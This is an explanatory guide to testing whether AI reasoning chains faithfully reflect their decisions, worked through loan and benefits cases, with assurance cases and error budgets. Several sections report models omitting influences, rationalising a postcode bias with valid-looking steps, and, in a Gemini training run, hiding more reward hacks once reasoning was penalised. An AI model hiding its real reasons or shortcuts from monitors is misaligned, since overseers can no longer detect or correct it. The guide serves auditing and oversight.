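A hint test covers only the influences that the tester thought to plant. A model whose reasoning mentions the manager's note every time may still use the postcode without mentioning it.

It also looks for only one kind of error. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has models end each answer with a line listing the information they relied on. It distinguishes omissions, which leave out information that influenced the answer, from false attributions, which list information that did not. False attributions matter in Amara's case because a chain that gives the 45% calculation as the reason, when the postcode determined the decision, contains both errors. Under the paper's scoring, a model that lists everything or nothing gets 50%, so neither habit earns a good score.

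Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may only make an explanation incomplete. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers that changed with the hint came with reasoning that never mentioned it. But when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. So the model used the reasoning even though it omitted the hint. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning steps. For example, the manager's note might lead the model to write a harsher account of Amara's finances, which might then lead to the refusal.

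This fairly corrects the claim that such chains play no part in the decision, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, who mainly wants to know about the manager's note. Zaman and Srivastava also show that sampling more chains can reveal a hint. With 16 attempts, one model disclosed the professor's opinion at least once in nearly 90% of cases, though extra attempts hardly helped with metadata hints. An applicant normally gets one explanation, so the finding is more useful for audits, where staff can run the same case many times.

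### Cutting or altering a step

If the steps produce the answer, changing the steps should sometimes change the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in several ways on a 175-billion-parameter model. Later work has used two of these tests heavily. One cuts the chain of reasoning short and asks the model to answer immediately. The other inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there.

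Researchers gave a model a question in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. So it was following its written steps on that problem. Across eight sets of questions, the effect of the written reasoning varied widely. It changed the answer in less than 10% of cases on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but in more than 60% on a set of algebra problems.

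Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version on newer but still small models. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024:

| Problems | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the altered step | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
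|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model relied more on its written steps when the problem was hard for it. The kind of alteration explains little of this difference, since changing numbers in the steps led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems, compared with 3.9% on the grade-school ones.

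The last column, which covers responses that followed the altered step to a wrong answer, is more reliable than the split between "ignored" and "corrected". Two people labelled 500 responses and agreed every time on which ones belonged in the last column. Another language model sorted the remaining responses into "ignored" and "corrected", and rewording its instructions changed the overall share of "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

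A lender can run both tests on Amara's case. To cut the chain, it stops the model after "Amara earns $3,000 a month" and asks for a decision. If the model already refuses her in nearly every run, the 45% calculation probably made no difference. To alter the chain, it changes the calculated share to 35% and lets the model continue.

Neither result is conclusive. A good model should correct the wrong 35% figure, so an unchanged refusal may show careful reasoning. The model may also reach the same answer with and without its steps because the case is easy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that this kind of agreement occurs mostly when the model already has a strong leaning, and that unfaithful reasoning is more common when its leaning is weak. If the decision does change, the lender learns that the steps affect it, but not why the model wrote them. Jia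 and Mu therefore limit their claim to the link from the written chain to the answer.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that was given the entire reasoning chain.

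### Asking the question and its reverse

The hint and alteration tests create artificial situations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, using only pairs for which giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction.

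In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument seems acceptable on its own, but the two conflict when read together.

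The researchers used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair only if three things were true:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward "yes" or "no" across similar questions.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%, or two pairs. Yet DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed only 39% and 25% of hints, respectively, in Anthropic's study. A good result on one test of faithfulness is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another. All these models are now old, and current ones could do better or worse on either test.

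Some flagged pairs have innocent explanations. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer qualified. They acknowledge that rewording a question may also lead a model to recall different facts, although they found signs of the bias inside the model before it began to reason.

A lender can run the equivalent test by asking the model in one run whether to approve Amara and in another whether to refuse her. This needs only two runs and will detect a model that tends to say yes to either question. It won't detect a consistent bias, because a model biased against her postcode will answer "refuse" both times, and both chains will contain the same valid calculation.

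Changing the case is a better way to test whether the checked steps produced the decision. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors a chain presents as decisive and compares the model's behaviour with what the chain implies. Amara's chain implies that she would get the loan if her repayments were $1,050, and that her postcode is irrelevant. The lender can test both claims by changing each detail in her file and running it again. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly judges reasoning by whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answer to a changed case. Of all these tests, editing real files is probably the most useful to a lender, because it measures the lender's own decisions. But it can miss an influence if the file contains the same information twice, for example if the postcode is removed but the file still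 names Amara's street.

### Scoring support and reliance together

The tests above say nothing about whether a step is correct, and a solver says nothing about whether the model used the facts that support it. Pramanik and colleagues combine the two in NSF-CoT, which they built for questions that come with a set of facts. It works in three stages:

1. It turns the facts and each reasoning step into simple logical statements.
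2. It estimates which facts the model relied on while writing each step, by considering how the step would have differed if the facts had been different.
3. It checks each step with a solver and a language-model judge.

Each step gets three scores. Groundedness measures whether the full set of facts supports the step. "Validity", in the special sense used here, measures whether the facts the model *relied on* support it. Utility measures whether the step helps reach the final answer. NSF-CoT combines them into one faithfulness score.

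The first two scores can differ. Suppose Amara's chain includes the step "The repayments are too high for her income". The salary and repayment figures in her file support this, so the step is grounded. If changing those figures doesn't alter the step but changing her postcode does, the model relied on a fact that doesn't support the step, and the second score should be low. Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT would still pass the step, because it needs only to find premises that entail it, whether or not the model used them.

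Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT outperformed perturbation tests and two other kinds of faithfulness check on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, and that it also found steps that harmed the model's final decision. These results are encouraging, but no one seems to have tried the method on decisions about people. The method could also miss the top-right case in Amara's table. If the model decided by postcode but then used the salary figure to write its calculation, each step would rest on the right facts, and the postcode's influence would lie outside the chain. A lender should therefore look at the separate scores and also test whether changes to the file alter the final decision.

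### When training penalises the reasoning

A result that Google published in October 2026 shows the danger of training away bad reasons found in a model's chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacks are shortcuts that get a high score in training without doing the task properly.

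According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number also rose by 26%, the shortcuts it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled.

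This was one small run, and no production model came from it. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in this one. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

Rewarding a model for chains that pass a logic check is a milder form of the same pressure. The effect may be smaller because the check doesn't target mentions of a bad reason, but the model can still earn the reward by leaving out steps the checker would reject. If Amara's chain included the step "her postcode suggests a risk", a checker would rightly reject it. Training on that rejection might stop the model from using postcodes, or only from mentioning them. To find out which, the lender would have to change the postcodes in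 the files and see whether the decisions change.

Models don't always disclose what influenced their answers, even when training doesn't penalise disclosure. According to Young, Chen and colleagues trained models without such a penalty in settings that encouraged reward hacking, and the models mentioned the hacks less than 2% of the time. Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training for correct answers makes models more open. Anthropic's study found that this training helped at first and then stopped helping, while *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which it lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. A team that trains its own model should run the same faithfulness tests before and after training, and keep the test cases out of the training data.

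### Computing the decision from the steps

Another approach is to have the model write only the steps and a separate program work out the answer from them. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) applies part of this idea to steps in ordinary language. The model writes an "executable explanation", a list of operations that must not reveal the final answer or any intermediate results. A second program then tries to reach the answer from this list alone, without seeing the original problem. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the steps, and ordinary software for tasks such as arithmetic.

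Yang measured what share of the model's correct answers the second program could reproduce. The average was 98.1% for grade-school mathematics and 94.9% for questions about computer code, but 38.5% for questions that require combining facts from several articles. The share also depended on how the prompt asked for steps. On a set of hard reasoning problems, ordinary chain-of-thought prompts and prompts to plan first gave similar accuracy (71.5% and 70.0%), but the second program failed to reproduce 4.2% of the correct answers from the ordinary prompts and 54.3% of those from the planning prompts.

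Yang interprets a low failure rate as more faithful reasoning, which seems too generous. A low rate shows only that the steps are *sufficient* to reach the answer. The 45% calculation is sufficient to refuse Amara, so the second program would reproduce the refusal even if the model had decided by postcode. The method solves this problem only if the lender issues the second program's answer instead of the model's.

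Logic-LM and similar systems, which Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) call "solver-augmented", already work this way. For Amara, the solver would receive her income, her repayments and the 40% rule, and the refusal would follow only from those formulas. Changing her repayments to $1,050 would change the result. Her postcode couldn't cause a refusal directly, because no rule mentions it. Using a solver ensures that the steps produce the answer, whereas the alteration test can only check this for a sample of alterations.

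The model still decides what goes into the formulas. Suppose Amara's payslips also show an average of $500 a month in overtime. There are several ways for her postcode to affect the outcome before the solver starts:

- **Facts.** The model can record only the $3,000 salary, which makes the share 45%, or include the overtime, which makes it 39%.
- **Rules.** The policy may let long-standing customers borrow up to 50% of income, and the model can overlook that rule.
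- **Readings.** "Income" may mean pay before tax or after it.

As with the model biased toward Charlie, the solver's record would not show why the model made its choices. This problem is greatest in ambiguous tasks, which leave a model the most room to choose. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2025) note in *FLARE* that methods which rely on external solvers also struggle with these tasks.

### Does assurance need faithfulness?

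Some people will argue that if a decision is right, it does not matter whether the checked steps produced it. Charlie qualified for his benefits whatever went on inside the model, and we do not reject a correct proof because its author guessed the theorem first. This is a strong argument, and it explains why a lender might reasonably spend its first year's budget on checking rules and facts instead of studying the model.

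But suppose a second applicant, Ben, has the same salary, overtime and repayments as Amara and a different postcode. The model includes Ben's overtime, calculates 39% and approves him, but it leaves out Amara's, calculates 45% and refuses her. In both cases, every figure it uses is in the payslips and every step follows from the ones before.

If the lender's policy counts overtime as income, the decision to refuse Amara is wrong. The premise "Amara's income is $3,000" is false, because $3,000 is only her salary. The assurance questions cover this error, since one of them is whether the premises are true. But a checker that looks for $3,000 in the file will find it and pass the premise. The checker also has to go through every payment in the file and check whether the formulas account for it.

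If the policy doesn't mention overtime, the unfairness is harder to detect. Both readings of "income" are defensible, so both decisions can pass every check on the steps, the premises and the translation. The lender has still refused Amara because of where she lives, even though her finances are identical to Ben's. A reviewer can't discover this from Amara's file alone, because the unfairness lies in the difference between her treatment and Ben's.

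The reply works only when the rules fix in advance which facts count and what the terms mean, leaving the model no choice between acceptable readings. When the model does have a choice, the lender can still test whether the postcode affects decisions without a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. It can take 500 real files, change only the postcode and any other details that reveal the area, and run them again. It should also run the unchanged files twice, because a model's decisions can vary by chance. If 10 decisions change between the two ordinary runs and 35 change with the new postcodes, mostly to refusals, the postcode is affecting decisions.

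That test can show that the system discriminates, but not why Amara herself was refused. A lender that owes her that reason, by law or under its own policy, still needs an explanation that is faithful in her case. The lender can make such an explanation much easier to produce by writing a definition of income into the rules and having ordinary software add up the payments, so that the model doesn't have to decide how to treat her overtime.

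## Reporting a verified result to people

The solver proves the formula qualifies(Charlie), but Charlie reads a sentence that, in most systems, a language model writes. The solver's certificate covers only the formula, so if the model writes "Charlie may qualify, subject to review", it has changed the decision after the last check.

### Computing the conclusion from the result

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) found that misleading text near a verified result often made small open models misreport it. To avoid this, they recommend that software compute the stated conclusion directly from the verified result and that the model write only the text around it. This adds little work, because a program that catches every misreported conclusion must already work out the correct one and can print it.

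A benefits office can write one sentence in advance for each possible result:

| Solver's result | Sentence the software prints |
|---|---|
| The rules and facts entail that Charlie qualifies | "Charlie qualifies for the benefit in 2023." |
| They entail that he does not | "Charlie does not qualify for the benefit in 2023." |
| They entail neither | "We cannot decide yet, because the file does not show where Charlie lives." |
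| They contradict each other | "We cannot decide yet. A caseworker will look into conflicting information." |
| The solver ran out of time | "We cannot decide yet. A caseworker will review the case." |

The last three rows matter most, because a model asked to put "neither" into friendly English could easily produce a polite refusal. The software also can't print "in 2023" until the team adds the missing year to qualifies(Charlie).

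The text a model writes around a verified result can still mislead readers. "Charlie qualifies for the benefit in 2023" is correct, but if the model adds "as long as he stays in school", the sentence now includes a condition that isn't in the rule. Software can fill in the names, dates and amounts and copy the rule word for word, which leaves less for the model to get wrong.

### Translating the explanation back

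Whatever the model does write can be tested by turning it back into a certificate and comparing that with the original. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, did this for financial compliance workflows. One of their certificates lists the seven stages by which a case can get from regulatory reporting to a regulatory check. A small neural network writes an explanation of the certificate, a second network rebuilds the certificate from the explanation alone, and an ordinary program compares the facts in the two versions:

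soundness = facts in both versions ÷ facts in the rebuilt version

coverage = facts in both versions ÷ facts in the original

Suppose Charlie's certificate contains five facts, and the explanation gives three of them and adds that he is a student. The rebuilt version has four facts, so soundness is 3/4 and coverage is 3/5. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if the rebuilt version has no wrong facts at all. These are the results on 420 certificates:

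| Method | Sound explanations |
|---|---|
| Small networks, best single setting | 61.7% |
| General language models, best of 16 pairings | 76.1% |
| Small networks, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| The same, with styles of explanation left out of training | 82.4% |

The 90.0% probably overstates the method's performance. For some kinds of certificate, the system wrote an explanation with each of the 37 settings and kept the one with the best coverage after back-translation, so the same check was used to choose the explanation and to score it. The general models' explanations were not selected this way. However, the second network fails on 3.6% of correct explanations, so some of the rejected explanations were correct. The people who run the workflows found the explanations understandable, but the researchers did no formal study with readers.

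Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 had the right names in the wrong roles. In Charlie's case, such an error would be "Charlie is Bob's parent", which a search for invented names would miss. Omissions are a bigger worry, because an explanation that leaves out an assumption can still be sound. An office should therefore require each explanation to include all the rules, facts and assumptions, as well as to be sound.

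The comparison also has to use the formal versions, because two English texts can look alike and mean different things. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested this on access policies, the settings that control who can open which files in a cloud service. They had models explain each policy, rebuild it from the explanation and explain the rebuilt version. For the reasoning models, the average similarity between the two explanations ranged from 90.7% to 96.0%, while the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests as the original ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%.

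### A checked summary for reviewers

The same researchers built PolicySummarizer, a tool that works out exactly which files a policy opens. The exact description can be unreadable (for one short policy it ran to over 4,000 characters), so a language model shortens it. The tool then compares the two versions by calculating what share of the file names covered by either are covered by both. If that share is below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact description instead.

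Of the short versions of 546 Amazon policies, 497 fully matched the exact version, but 27 had almost nothing in common with it, so the fallback is necessary. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring an exact match for high-assurance reviews. That seems right, because a summary can score 99.9% and still omit the one file that should have stayed private.

A user study of the tool included 41 graduate students and software engineers. In one task, participants had to work out what access a policy allowed. The policy contained several narrow statements and one broad statement that opened every storage folder. In the other task, they compared an old and a new policy that looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer was that nothing had changed.

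| Question | Correct with the raw policy | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy open? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Give an example outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What does the new policy add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| What does the new policy remove? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

On the last and hardest question, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. The gain on the second question could be chance (p = 0.18).

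Everyone worked with the raw policy first because the summary largely reveals the answer, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues make a deliberately cautious estimate that a second look alone could have raised the last score from 16 to about 28. About ten more people than that got it right with the tool. The study is good evidence that people can use an accurate summary, but it did not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

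### Do written steps help people catch errors?

In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, half of them answered wrongly. Each of five groups had 25 people, who earned a bonus for every correct judgment:

| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
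|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning helped people accept right answers and made no difference to wrong ones. These figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgments. A study would need over 700 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 54% to 47%.

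In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people. They gave participants difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answer, and varied whether the answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. Participants relied more on both right and wrong answers when they came with explanations. They relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself.

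This result conflicts with the flat 54% for full reasoning, but the two experiments showed people different things. The chatbot's explanations gave supporting details for its answer, so they were closer to the one-sided arguments in the table, which also slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers. A report for applicants or caseworkers will usually look more like a supporting argument than pages of raw reasoning, so the chatbot result, though less comforting, is probably more relevant.

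People also notice some errors much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable. Some chains had a planted error, and the researchers asked directly whether the reasoning contained one:

| Chain | Participants who reported an error |
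|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who read an error-free chain of reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Confident wording such as "clearly" lowered the share who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but did not change how much people said they trusted the system. Moral judgments are an unusual test, and some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention.

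The low figure for missing steps is a problem for solver-based reports. A solver reliably finds contradictions among the formulas it has, but it helps least with missing steps, which are the errors people most often overlook. If the system never loads an exception, the solver won't report it and most readers won't notice. Asking people to "review the reasoning" is therefore a weak safeguard. The report should list the exceptions that could apply so that readers can check them.

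Layout matters too, and people's preferences are a poor guide to which layout works best. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning with 50 participants. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of clean examples. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, got 13 of the 50 preference votes, but participants using it found only 57.1% of errors and raised false alarms in 19.2% of clean examples. Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments, and every final answer was right, so the study can't show which layout stops people from accepting a wrong decision. The results are still a reason to try plain steps before more elaborate formats.

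### What a "verified" label does

No controlled trial seems to have tested a "verified" label on solver-checked output. The closest evidence comes from a university course that used AI-written study materials checked by a tutor. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), students used the label as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves. They trusted the tutor, whom they knew, rather than the model. If the checking becomes careless, for example because there is too much material, the label can stay in place and readers would have no way to tell. The paper proposes keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when.

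Automatic labels can also be wrong. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people tried a tool that marks claims in articles as "verified" or "misleading". In 29 judgments of misleading claims, the tool was right 12 times and the participants 15 times, and most of the mistakes involved claims marked as verified. The claims may have been hard to judge, so this doesn't prove that the label misled anyone.

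When a solver does the checking, the label "verified" can also mislead. An engineer takes it to mean that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but an applicant will probably think somebody confirmed the facts. The wording "The software checked that this decision follows from the facts below" is longer but much harder to misread.

### The effort of checking

Explanations disappoint partly because checking them takes work. Lim and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and others that people check an explanation only when the effort is low enough, and an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations help only when readers can use them to verify the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance but takes more effort. Links to sources can make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only add to what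 the reader has to check.

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office handles 40 cases a day, each with three facts to confirm. If finding each fact in the file takes two minutes, checking them all takes four hours, and nobody will do that for long. If the report links each fact to the relevant line of the source document, and checking it takes ten seconds, the same work takes 20 minutes.

Linking claims to their evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface (by 0.44 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect), but their reliance on the model's answers didn't change significantly. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. However, a study of 26 people could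 easily miss a real effect, and several participants ran short of time.

Showing more detail can also backfire when the detail is wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of systems that display the features they detected before giving a prediction. Mistakes in those features seemed to lead people to reject correct predictions, and letting people correct the features may have reduced the problem. The effect was small, but it matters for a checker like VeriCoT because most of the tax answers whose reasoning chains failed verification were right. Marking such an answer "failed" in red could do more harm than noting that one fact needs evidence and providing a box to add it.

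### A report for Charlie

Suppose the rule book also excludes children in paid apprenticeships, and Charlie left that question on the form blank. The office lets caseworkers assume that a blank means "no". Charlie's report could look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Charlie qualifies for the benefit in 2023. |
| **Rule** | "A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, unless the child is in a paid apprenticeship." (Rule 4, 2023 edition) |
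| **Facts we used** | 1. Charlie was born in 2005 (application form, page 1). 2. Bob is Charlie's parent (form, page 1). 3. Charlie lives with Bob (form, page 2). |
| **Assumptions we added** | 4. A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. 5. Charlie is not in a paid apprenticeship. The form has no answer to this question. |
| **Reasons** | Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 (1, 4), so he is under 21. He lives with his parent (2, 3) and we assume he is not in a paid apprenticeship (5). Rule 4 therefore applies. |
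| **What we checked** | On 14 March 2023, software checked that the decision follows from the rule, facts and assumptions above, and that they do not contradict each other. |
| **What we did not check** | We did not compare the birth year with a birth certificate, ask for proof of address, or contact an employer. |
| **If you disagree** | Tell us the number of any line that is wrong, or what is missing, by phone, by letter or at the office by 14 April. You do not need new documents to ask for a review. A caseworker who did not work on this decision will look at it and reply in writing. |

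Software can produce every line of this notice from the verified result, the rule book and the case file. A model might add a short introduction or put the reasons into simpler English, and back-translation could test what it writes. The law may require a notice to contain more.

Line 5 is the most important line in the report because it states the one guess on which the decision depends. Without that guess, the solver would have returned "possible but not forced", because nothing in the file rules out an apprenticeship. A report that listed only the facts would omit the guess and look just as convincing.

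The heading "Reasons" is accurate only if the software derived the decision from these lines. If a model made the decision and wrote them afterwards, the office should call that row "How the rules support this decision" and record under "What we did not check" that the office doesn't know whether the model used these reasons.

A refusal needs more care because the applicant has to know what would change it. If a 19-year-old who lives alone is refused, the report should name the condition that failed ("you must live with a parent") and the line of the form that led to the failure.

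Before using such a report, an office can test it on its own caseworkers. It takes old cases and plants an error in half of the reports, such as a wrong birth year, a missing exception, or an assumption that the file contradicts. Some caseworkers get the full report, and others get only the decision and the file. The office counts how many wrong decisions each group accepts, how many right ones each group rejects, and how long they take. Asking caseworkers which version they prefer would be quicker but may mislead, since the favourite format in Lim and colleagues' study was one of the worst for finding errors.

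## Deciding whether to rely on the system in high-stakes work

An office that has tested its rules, translator, solver and reports still has to decide whether the system may send Charlie a decision that no caseworker has read. Safety engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use an assurance case for this kind of judgment: a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is fit for a stated use.

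### One claim about one use

The argument starts from a single claim that is narrow enough to test, such as "Of the decisions on new benefit claims that the system issues without a caseworker in 2027, at most 4% are wrong." "The system is accurate" is too vague. If the office later wants the system to review existing benefit claims, it needs to state a new claim about the system and gather new evidence, because those files contain different documents and different mistakes.

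The office then splits the claim into parts that it can support separately:

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Legal review, old cases near each boundary, a solver search for clashes | An exception that nobody wrote down |
| The facts are right | A random sample of files compared with registers and employers | True entries with a relevant payment left out |
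| The translation is right | Good and deliberately broken steps, with separate counts for each | A translator that silently corrects wrong figures |
| The steps are valid | A certificate that a separate program rechecks, and a consistency test for every applicant | A bug that the solver and the checker share |
| The system reports the result correctly | Sentences that software prints from the solver's result | Text that a model adds around them |
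| Failures go to a person | A log that traces every unresolved case to a caseworker | A timeout recorded as a refusal |

If the rules and facts are right, the formulas mean the same as the sentences, and the conclusion follows, then the decision is right and the applicant receives it unchanged. Any case that fails a check goes to a caseworker, and the claim that the system decides correctly doesn't cover it. Without the last row, the office would have to defend the system's result on every file it receives, including the unreadable ones.

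No row covers faithfulness, meaning whether these steps produced the decision. If the office also wants to tell Charlie *why* the system approved him, it has to add the claim that they did and support it with different evidence, such as tests on altered files.

Assurance cases can become a formality. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe anyway. An office can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to challenge the argument, and by writing down in advance which test results would make it withdraw the claim.

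### An error budget

An error budget gives each part of the claim a maximum rate of faults. These figures are invented but plausible for a well-run benefits system:

| Part | Decisions with this fault | Per 10,000 decisions issued |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | 0.5% | 50 |
| Wrong or missing fact | 2% | 200 |
| Wrong translation | 1% | 100 |
| Invalid step | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong report | 0.1% | 10 |
| Any fault, at most | 3.6% | 360 |

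The total relies on a simple fact about probability, called the union bound. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(any fault) ≤ 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.001 = 0.036

The bound holds whether or not the faults are independent. The sum counts a decision twice if it has both a wrong fact and a wrong translation, so it can be too high but never too low. Assuming independence would give 1 − (0.995 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.999), or 3.56%, which is almost the same as the bound. If the faults cluster in the same messy files, as few as 200 of the 10,000 decisions might contain one. Some faulty decisions still come out right, for instance when a birth year is wrong by one and the applicant is nowhere near 21.

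The solver's 0% means "too small to affect the total" rather than zero, since even Lean's kernel has had bugs. A perfect solver would therefore leave the total at 3.6%. Factual errors account for more than half of that, so if the office halved their rate by checking birth years against a register, the total would fall to 2.6%.

Teams can easily measure the rates on the wrong set of cases. In the tests of Amazon's service, 10 wrong approvals were 0.6% of all decisions but 5.6% of approvals. If the office measures its faults on all 10,000 claims, but the system issues only 3,000 decisions and refers the rest, all 360 faulty cases could be among those 3,000, which would make the limit 12%. The office should therefore measure every rate on the decisions that the system issues.

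A low average fault rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If the missing rule covers apprentices, the 50 rule errors may fall on all 50 apprentices who apply, making the fault rate 0.5% overall but 100% for apprentices. The mistake in the French family-benefits simulator was of this kind, because it could affect only families with one child in the overseas territories. An assurance case therefore needs separate fault-rate limits for groups that a single wrong rule would affect as a whole.

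The union bound becomes useless when there are very many parts. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave an example involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row. He said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the success rate is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The union bound gives a maximum failure rate of 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%, which is true of any system.

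### How many test cases are enough

The error rates in a budget have to come from tests, and showing that a rate is low takes a large test. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if the system were wrong in 0.1% of cases or more, it would get all 3,000 right less than one time in 20. A test of 3,000 cases with no errors therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. The exact minimum for this claim is 2,995 cases, and dividing 3 by the target rate gives nearly the same answer without logarithms.

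Every error found makes the required test longer:

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

The team has to fix the number of test cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. It also can't repair the one error it found and retest on the same 3,000 cases, because the system has then been fitted to them and a clean second run is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

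The test cases must be a random sample of the claims the system will decide, including bad scans, and people who haven't seen the system's output must determine the right answer for each one. Two officials spending 15 minutes each on 3,000 files need 1,500 hours. They will also make mistakes. If their joint answer is wrong in 1% of cases, about 30 disagreements with the system will be their fault, so someone has to check each disagreement before counting it as a system error.

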